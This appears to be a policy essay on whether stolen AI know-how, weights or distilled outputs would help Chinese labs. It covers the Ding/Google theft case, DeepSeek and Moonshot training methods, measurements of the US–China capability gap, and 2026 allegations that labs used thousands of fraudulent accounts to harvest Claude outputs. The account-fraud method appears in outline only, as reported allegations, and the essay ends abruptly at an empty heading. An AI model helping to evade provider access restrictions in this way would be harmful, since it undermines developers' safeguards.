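
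They first took a small, up-to-date model and removed recent improvements from it one at a time. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. They then compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of notable models in 2023 gave a factor of 352. The switch to Chinchilla scaling added a factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefit depends on size.

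The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from tiny models, and small errors in the measured trend would change it a lot. The study also stopped at methods from 2023 and ran no experiments on data, so it leaves open how much today's secrets depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because their labs were making runs larger. If so, labs short of chips might find methods suited to small runs, and would find few of those in an American lab's files.

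The same paper gives a simple formula for the extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of a lab's methods and T is its training computation. Suppose a victim has T = 100, a thief has T = 10, and both have A = 10. Their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. If the victim discovers methods that raise its A to 100, its capability rises to 10,000. The thief can steal those methods and understand them perfectly, but its capability stays at 100 until it gets more chips.

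Scale is less of a barrier for the large Chinese labs, however, than this suggests. Gundlach and colleagues calculated their factor of 352 for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, and Moonshot used more than 200 times as many operations to train K2. The methods that American labs keep secret may need still larger runs, but outsiders cannot know.

Methods whose benefits depend on scale can even be more valuable to steal, if the thief has enough chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these methods may look unimpressive in small tests, so a lab has to commit to a large, expensive training run to find out whether they work. A thief who reads the result avoids that risk, just as the Soviet Union did not have to wonder whether an implosion bomb would work.

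### Keeping a training run going

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with its code and its engineers' logbook, an unusually frank record of what training a large model involves. The engineers trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 accelerators over about two months. They restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and hardware failures caused an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts, according to *OPT*, a summary of Meta's paper. By the calculation in *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the logbook, the job was running only 52 to 59% of the time.

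Besides the hardware problems, the model's error sometimes shot up suddenly, and the engineers had to work out what to do while nearly a thousand accelerators sat idle or kept training a model that was getting worse. They usually restarted from a saved copy with a smaller step size. Once they switched optimizers from Adam to SGD in the middle of the run, but the model stopped improving and they switched back. Experiments on small models had not prepared them for all of these problems. A talk about the project at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered the limits of applying small-scale results to large models.

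ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a guide for people who train models, ranks public logbooks among the best sources on unstable runs and good settings. A leading lab's private logbook would presumably be even better. But a reader can learn from even a complete logbook only what its owner knew. Meta's OPT-175B was roughly as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had built two years earlier, and someone who followed Meta's logbook faithfully would have ended up with a model of about that quality.

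Engineers have since turned much of this know-how into software. In 2022, restarting a run often required an engineer with some experience of when and how to do it. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, there were 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Automated systems handled 99% of the recoveries, according to a talk on sam.onl (2026). By then, most of the experience needed for restarts was in software, which a thief can copy. A thief may not need to steal it, though, because Argonne National Laboratory teaches automatic restarts in its course.

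A training run can go uninterrupted and still produce a disappointing model. Meta released its next model family, Llama 4, in April 2025. It had been training the models on more than 100,000 H100s and expected to invest over $60 billion that year, mostly in data centers and servers. But the models did not match the best from OpenAI and Google, and Meta postponed the largest one. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI group. It also offered some researchers at rival labs pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million.

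Meta already had the chips, the published papers and the records of its earlier models, so a lack of its own records cannot explain the disappointment, though poor management might. But Meta's leaders evidently thought they lacked the right people, and they would hardly have offered so much if papers and public code contained most of what those people know. This does not show how much the rivals' private files would have helped.

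### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

The best-documented theft of know-how from a leading AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal account in May 2022, about three weeks before he received emails about becoming chief technology officer of a Beijing startup. He copied text from Google's files into Apple's note-taking app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google did not notice for a year and a half. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

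The documents described the design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips in a single supercomputer. All seven categories of trade secrets in the case concerned this infrastructure, not model weights or training methods.

In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in Shanghai, and that November pitched it to investors in Beijing. A few days later Ding sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding had told investors that only ten people in the world could do this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

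Nobody has publicly shown that Ding used the documents. Prosecutors argued that they let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", while Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them". Ding had little time to use them, since Google locked Ding out of its network about five weeks after the pitch, and the FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before a one-way flight to Beijing. The case is therefore a poor test of whether the know-how was usable. The case of Yu Long, who was arrested with documents on jet engines, is a poor test for the same reason.

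Some of what Ding took probably wasn't usable. A TPU design is little use without a factory that can make such an advanced chip, and American export controls keep Chinese companies from using the best factories. Ding worked on software for another kind of chip, the GPU. One of the prosecutors told the jury that Ding wanted more than "his knowledge and experience could get him", which, if true, is a reason to doubt that Ding could have absorbed the chip designs. The software for coordinating chips was closer to Ding's job, so Zhisuan would have had both the documents and somebody who understood them, as Sinovel did.

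The defense also argued that Google had not properly protected its secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Access to know-how is harder to restrict than access to weights, because engineers need to read it to do their work, whereas a company can let people use a model through a controlled system without giving them its weights.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called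 the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A better organized thief would have been harder to catch, so the weakness of this attempt is no reason to expect the next one to fail.

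### When know-how becomes text

Lohn argues that companies are making their know-how easier to steal. China has benefited from stolen blueprints, but it would benefit more from knowing how to turn them into working machines. Lohn's example is the EUV lithography machine, which is difficult to build even from stolen designs and takes decades of engineers' experience to keep running. Companies that want AI agents to take over some of this work have to put that experience into a form the agents can read, and hackers can then copy it.

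Lohn doesn't measure how much know-how companies have written down, and their engineers will still know some things they can't put into words. But the argument is stronger for AI research than for lithography, because nearly all the work happens on computers. An agent that fixes a failing training run can leave a log of every command it tried and what happened next, while a technician who aligns a mirror by feel leaves no record of how. If the agent also designed the run, perhaps no engineer knows more about it than the log contains. The log might not explain why the fix worked, but a thief could often use it anyway.

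If 10,000 agents each wrote a million tokens a day, these logs would total more than 3.6 trillion tokens in a year, or about 15 terabytes of text. Lindsay would have expected that much stolen text to overwhelm the thief's analysts.

Language models are likely to weaken that argument a great deal. At one megabyte per document, a petabyte of stolen data contains a billion documents, which would keep a human analyst busy for about 20,000 years. If a model read only the first 1,000 tokens of each document, and one accelerator could process 5,000 tokens a second, a hundred accelerators would finish in about 23 days.

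The model would make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the documents are valuable, and the model picks out 900 of them but also wrongly picks one in every thousand of the rest. The analysts would receive 900 valuable documents mixed with about a million worthless ones. A better model could read the selected documents more carefully and reduce them to a number that people could manage. No public evidence shows how well any intelligence agency does this. An agency would not need a stolen model to do it, though, since Chinese labs make models that read documents well.

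A model can also help the thief understand what it has found by translating documents, explaining unfamiliar terms and suggesting what a missing step might be. Sinovel needed Karabasevic to deal with error messages in the stolen code, and a coding agent could now do some of that work. In Cohen and Levinthal's formula, this raises γ, the share of outside knowledge that a firm can use, without the years of research normally needed to raise it.

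The help is limited because a model cannot find what nobody recorded. If the staff at the ceramics firm never wrote down that they add forty degrees to the kiln readings, searching the firm's archive will not reveal it. A model might infer from photographs of the cracked blades that the kiln was too cool, but the thief would still have to fire more blades to find out by how much.

### Research judgment inside a model

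Although hackers cannot copy the judgment in a researcher's head, those who copy a model's weights also get whatever research judgment the model has. This kind of know-how therefore becomes easier to steal as models get better at research.

Researchers are still working out how to measure this judgment. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about TastyBench, reports experiments in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the merits of research papers from descriptions of their ideas and methods. The researchers were "quite confident" that frontier models did not have superhuman taste, but were reluctant to say the models were clearly worse than people. Labs have released much stronger models since then, so these conclusions may no longer hold.

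Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. The researchers themselves sometimes judge proposals differently, and Anthropic estimated that they would agree with the benchmark's verdicts only 77% of the time.

Judging a paper or a proposal is also easier than running a research program. Neither benchmark tests a model on a lab's most expensive decisions, such as whether to try an idea in a run on thousands of accelerators when it has only worked in small models.

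If a model did have good judgment, stealing it could be worth a lot of computing power. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on how efficiently a lab uses its computing power, because a lab that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this multiplier doubles every three months as models improve, and that the thief's models are six months behind the victim's. The stolen model's advantage over the thief's own would then be

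2^(6 ÷ 3) = 4

The thief's researchers would get as much from their experiments as if they had four times as many accelerators. This advantage would fall to twofold after three months and disappear after six, though the thief would keep any discoveries it had made. The thief would gain know-how this way, and would need much less absorptive capacity than it would to use a logbook, because it could ask the model what to try next.

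But the know-how in a stolen model would be general. Like the clever newcomers in Cohen and Levinthal's account, the model could lack knowledge specific to the firm. If the victim keeps its latest results in files that its agents look up when needed, the model might be excellent at choosing experiments and still contain none of those results, so the thief would have to steal the files as well.

A thief who had both the files and a model good at answering questions about them could ask the model to explain them. This would be the closest a hacker has come to having an insider like Karabasevic on hand. If a lab trained an internal model on its own code and experimental records, the model would be more useful to the lab's researchers, but its weights would also contain some of the lab's private know-how. A thief could then get that know-how from the model without the files. Labs have not disclosed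 how much they do this, so outsiders cannot tell how much know-how a thief would get with the model.

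## How well could Chinese AI labs absorb outside work by 2026?

Lindsay's argument relied mostly on the premise that Chinese industry struggles to absorb foreign technology, even when it is acquired legally. This premise is unusually easy to check for AI, because Chinese labs have worked with published American research for years and have described in detail what they did with it.

### From LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1

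Some of these labs knew a good deal about language models before most of the world noticed them. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019, and it released its first GLM model in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT appeared, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.) Between 2021 and 2024, the leading AI conference NeurIPS accepted 643 papers with authors at Tsinghua, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

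Even so, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama models and their architecture. The best-known case is Yi-34B, which the Beijing startup 01.AI released in November 2023. Users soon noticed that its architecture was the same as LLaMA's except for the names of two components, which 01.AI agreed to change back. The company had borrowed only the design, which Meta had published, and had trained the weights itself on about three trillion tokens. Meta had itself taken LLaMA's method of tracking word order from a 2021 paper by researchers at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen.

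A harder test came in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published o1's scores but kept the training method secret and hid most of the reasoning from users. In December, DeepSeek released V3, a strong general model. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview and about six weeks after the full version of o1. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for o1.

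Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. A lucky hire or a leak is a less likely explanation for two labs than for one. DeepSeek also had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1, it had published the training method it would later use for R1. When o1 showed that long reasoning was worth the extra compute, DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to build a similar model, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect of a firm that does its own research. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which might have made the work easier.

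### Methods of their own

DeepSeek's method for R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and a program rewards it for good answers. The usual approach at the time trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well the first should be expected to do. DeepSeek dropped the second model. Its method has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with each other:

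advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek first tried this on V3 without giving it any human examples of reasoning, and its score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

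Other developers soon took up the method. Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models and Nvidia for some of its Nemotron models, and Hugging Face added it to its free training software.

DeepSeek's other influential idea shrinks the working memory in which a model keeps its intermediate results about earlier text. In each layer, the model has many "attention heads", each of which looks back for a different kind of information. For every token, each head normally stores a key, which works like a label for finding the token again, and a value, which holds the information itself. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and its keys and values contain 128 numbers apiece. Stored in the ordinary way, they would take up

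61 × 128 × 2 × 128 ≈ 2 million numbers per token

DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, instead stores one list of 576 numbers per layer, from which the model can work out what every head needs:

61 × 576 ≈ 35,000 numbers per token

At two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs about 7 GB of memory instead of 400 GB. DeepSeek's advantage over most labs was smaller than this, because they had already reduced the memory by letting attention heads share keys and values. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model does this and still needs about seven times as much memory per token as V3. Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's method for Kimi K2, and Mistral followed V3's design closely in its Large 3 model of December 2025.

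K2 is also an example of a Chinese lab improving someone else's idea. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, a new way of calculating how much to adjust each weight during training. Moonshot tried Muon on large models and found that some of the scores inside the attention heads kept growing, which can ruin a training run. Its engineers added a step that shrinks the weights responsible whenever those scores pass a limit. They then trained K2 on all 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that had disrupted the training of Meta's OPT-175B three years earlier. Z.ai also used Muon, for GLM-4.5.

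Original work like this is good evidence of absorptive capacity, because improving a method takes much the same knowledge as using one without its developers' help. If Moonshot had merely copied Muon, it would have been like the British laboratory whose exact copy of a laser did not work. Nvidia and Mistral adopted the results, which is evidence that the Chinese labs did more than copy and that people outside China wanted their work.

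This evidence is limited because Jordan published Muon with an explanation and code, while a stolen file may come with neither. The evidence also comes from areas where these labs have worked, so we can't tell from their papers whether they would understand methods that matter only in training runs much larger than they have attempted.

### The models of 2026

Chinese labs now quickly adopt ideas from one another as well as from American labs. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a method in which a small component picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to look back at all of them. Less than five months later, in February 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5, which uses the same method. Recorded Future had already described Chinese companies as "proficient at adopting techniques" from both American peers and domestic rivals.

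The number of capable labs has also grown. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations releasing powerful open models in late 2025. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. In April 2026, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.6 Max and DeepSeek released V4. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

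K3's new attention method, Kimi Delta Attention, refines earlier work by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Moonshot says on Hugging Face that the architectural changes together make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning additional computation into ability. Even if the real gain is smaller, a lab could hardly get a model this large and novel to work without engineers who understand training thoroughly.

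### Measuring the gap

CAISI has published the most careful measurements of how far behind these models are. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

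It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, 400 more points of ability means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 did better. In June 2026 it matched GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so it was about six months behind.

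CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But for V4, CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

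Other estimates range from about two months to nine. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers naturally publish tests on which their models do well. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 on the private ones.

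Some estimates measure the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews reports in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

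The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the tests are. V4 got 97% on one mathematics exam, where GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a private test of translating programs into other languages, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. An average over many easy exams would show the two models as nearly equal. Percentages mean even less on chatbot leaderboards, which use people's votes to calculate Elo scores like those of chess players. If one model scores 1,500 and another 1,460, the gap is 2.7%, and users should prefer the first about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

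In May 2025, Recorded Future used Elo scores and expert assessments to estimate the gap at three to six months. This avoids the problem with percentages, but users may not notice differences that appear only on hard tasks.

The gap also depends on when labs release models. Suppose a Chinese model matches what American labs had six months earlier. If no Chinese lab releases anything better for four months, the gap grows to ten months, and it shrinks again when a better Chinese model comes out. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

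Even these figures are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, about five months after American models first passed that level in November 2025. But the 95% range for its score is 148 to 159. The bottom is below the score of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and the top is about level with the best American model of April 2026.

Two experts gave similar estimates. Lohn testified that the gap was about half a year, and Kyle Chan told a House committee the same month that it was "several months or more". The newest figure is the least favorable to China. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November 2026, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of a gap of up to nine months and linked it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. Nine months is an upper limit on what may happen,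 so it does not contradict the lower averages. The private tests, which deserve the most weight, suggest a gap of six to ten months.

The gap is different again for hacking, the use for which a stolen model might be most valuable. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only about four months behind. But UK AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows a much bigger gap on the hardest tasks. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best two publicly released models managed six and seven.

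Froman and McGuire (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, contrast this assessment with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. K3 may well have been comparable on many everyday tasks, but an American model could give a hacker full control of a target, which K3 could not do.

### What the labs lack

Skilled researchers do not make up for a shortage of chips. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes shortages at several stages of production. China cannot make 5-nanometer chips at scale. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Even if each were as good as an Nvidia H100, together they would have less than a fifth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI's figures imply for the largest American data center.

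Memory may be an even tighter limit. An AI accelerator has to read the model's weights over and over, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. According to the committee, China's main memory maker, CXMT, had not reached mass production of HBM, which left the country with almost no domestic supply. Even a factory that can make the processors cannot produce good accelerators without HBM. DeepSeek's compressed attention reduces the memory that each conversation needs, but not the memory needed to hold the weights.

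Chinese companies get around some of these limits by using foreign chips. The committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia and that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. At 40% of their theoretical speed, ByteDance's chips would need a little over three weeks to perform as much computation as Epoch AI tentatively estimates went into training GPT-5. The US government also began allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026. The committee says that the Chinese government approved purchases by three big companies and that more than 400,000 chips could arrive, though China had apparently bought none by the time Lohn testified in April.

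The shortage is real, but it varies between companies, and a licensing decision can change it. Meinhardt and colleagues note that smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power than Alibaba and put most of their effort into a single flagship model.

### Could they compete without Western supply?

The committee goes further and says that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without four things from abroad: chipmaking equipment, American chips rented through foreign cloud services, imported HBM, and capabilities taken from American models. The first three are hardware or access to it, and the evidence that China needs them is strong, at least in the short run. But American labs would not do well without foreign hardware either, since they depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and mostly Korean HBM. Dependence on imports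 shows where an industry is vulnerable, but it is a poor measure of how much its engineers understand.

The committee itself credits China with "some of the best AI engineering talent in the world" and says that hardware constraints have shaped the country's models but not stopped their progress. It was also arguing for half a dozen bills to tighten export controls, which gave it a reason to stress China's dependence on imports.

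The amount of computation a lab needs to train a model is better evidence of its skill. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and that the American company xAI used nearly 90 times as many for Grok 3, which came out a month later. R1 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. The comparison favors R1, because the version of Grok 3 in the index was not a reasoning model. Still, a lab without much skill could not have come close to Grok 3's score with so little computation.

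Only the fourth item on the committee's list, the capabilities taken from American models, bears directly on skill. If Chinese labs got most of their models' abilities that way, their benchmark scores would exaggerate what they can do themselves. But taking capabilities would not explain GRPO or compressed attention, because a model's answers do not contain a new method for training a model or storing its memory. Imported hardware and borrowed outputs may account for a good part of Chinese models' performance, but the original methods are evidence that the labs have knowledge of their own.

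### What this means for a thief

The best Chinese labs have the prior knowledge that Lindsay thought Chinese industry lacked. A lab that can find and repair a fault in Muon could probably adapt inference software to an unfamiliar model and understand much of a rival's training records. East Germany's experience suggests that thieves this close to the leaders also gain the most from each useful item, although they will already know much of what they steal.

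But even capable labs might not receive the stolen files. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are companies, and the hackers might work for a ministry or the military. Lindsay's premise about compartmentalized institutions applies to the handover from hackers to labs, and the labs' papers contain no evidence on whether it holds. Having a dozen capable labs gives the hackers more possible recipients, but sharing the files with all of them makes it more likely that somebody will talk, while giving them to only one leaves the others with no benefit. Labs that publish their methods and weights would also have to explain or hide the source of a sudden improvement.

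The value of a stolen model depends heavily on the size of the gap. The earlier calculation adds up the stolen model's remaining advantage over time, which comes to half the square of the gap. A four-month gap gives 8 and a nine-month gap gives about 40, so the value of a theft can differ fivefold between estimates that all amount to "a few months behind".

Hardware limits how much a Chinese lab could gain from stolen weights, however skilled the lab is, and the lab could not safely use all the chips it has access to. ByteDance can train its own models on rented servers in Malaysia, but anyone who put stolen American weights there would risk discovery by the server's owner or by a government that wants to stay on good terms with Washington. A thief would probably need chips inside China to work in secret, and those are in the shortest supply.

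## What does distillation show about taking capability from another lab?

There is no public record of a Chinese lab trying to use a stolen American model. But Chinese labs have been learning from American models for years through an easier method called distillation. They ask a model questions, save its answers and train their own models on them. Nobody has to break in, and the engineers who collect the answers are colleagues of those who use them, so labs avoid the problem of getting material from hackers.

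### How distillation works

The developer starts with prompts that cover the skill it wants, say 100,000 programming problems. It sends them to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for instance by running each program to see if it works. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers fragment by fragment, as it would with any other text. It then tests the student on new problems and keeps the data that helped.

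The original method, which three Google researchers published in 2015, conveys more. The teacher supplies its probabilities as well as its choice. Shown a picture of a dog, it might give 90% to dog, 8% to cat, 1.9% to cow and 0.1% to car. As Quanta Magazine explains, these numbers tell the student that dogs look a lot like cats and hardly at all like cars. Training reduces

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability of x) × log(student's probability of x)

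summed over every possible answer x. A student that sees only the word "dog" has to make do with −log(student's probability of "dog"), which contains nothing about cats. A language model has a probability for each of perhaps 160,000 tokens at every step, and American companies don't sell the full set. For this reason the original method doesn't work through their services, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI.

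A developer can also have the teacher clean its training data or grade the student's attempts. Grading is most useful where no simple check exists, such as deciding whether a large program still does everything it should after a model has rewritten it in another language.

### With and without permission

Labs routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Apple pays Google for the right to distill Gemini, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026). American labs also learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, for example, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes this use as lawful.

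The dispute is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China at all. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Whether outputs collected in violation of a company's terms count as stolen trade secrets is unsettled, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

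### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions to collect model outputs. On February 23 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the number of exchanges and the skills targeted by each company. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not name anyone responsible.

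In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter that Reuters saw. The company said Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day.

Lambert guessed that each exchange in the February campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The same guess applied to all four companies gives these totals:

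| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming these four companies, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

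None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models but called the practice widespread in both countries. CSET's translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, points out that it makes both claims.

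The flat denial is hard to believe, because Chinese researchers have published papers about distilling American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Such papers don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or the totals, and the public has to rely on American companies and agencies for those. Anthropic has commercial reasons to object to distillation, and it used its February post to argue for export controls.

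### What the taker has to supply

Distillation is the best available test of whether one AI lab can absorb what it takes from another. The copying lab gets many of the other model's answers but no information about how the other lab built it. To use the answers, it needs good prompts, software to filter the replies, engineers who can fit them into a training program, and chips.

Distillation takes more skill than it may seem. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse, and calls this "fundamentally a research problem". In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he says that getting the prompts is often the hardest part, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. For example, the open research project OpenThoughts found that students trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B did better than those trained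 on answers from DeepSeek's R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests. A lab that collected answers from the most famous model and trained on all of them might therefore gain less than it expected.

Training on the answers is fairly cheap. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K2 does, 400 billion tokens would take

6 × 32 billion × 400 billion ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

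or less than 3% of what K2's main training took. The reinforcement learning that follows costs much more, because the student has to write its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them.

The number of answers a company took is also a poor measure of how much it gained from them. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax took almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek, but MiniMax's models are not known to be better. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies, or it may have needed less help.

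### What students learn in experiments

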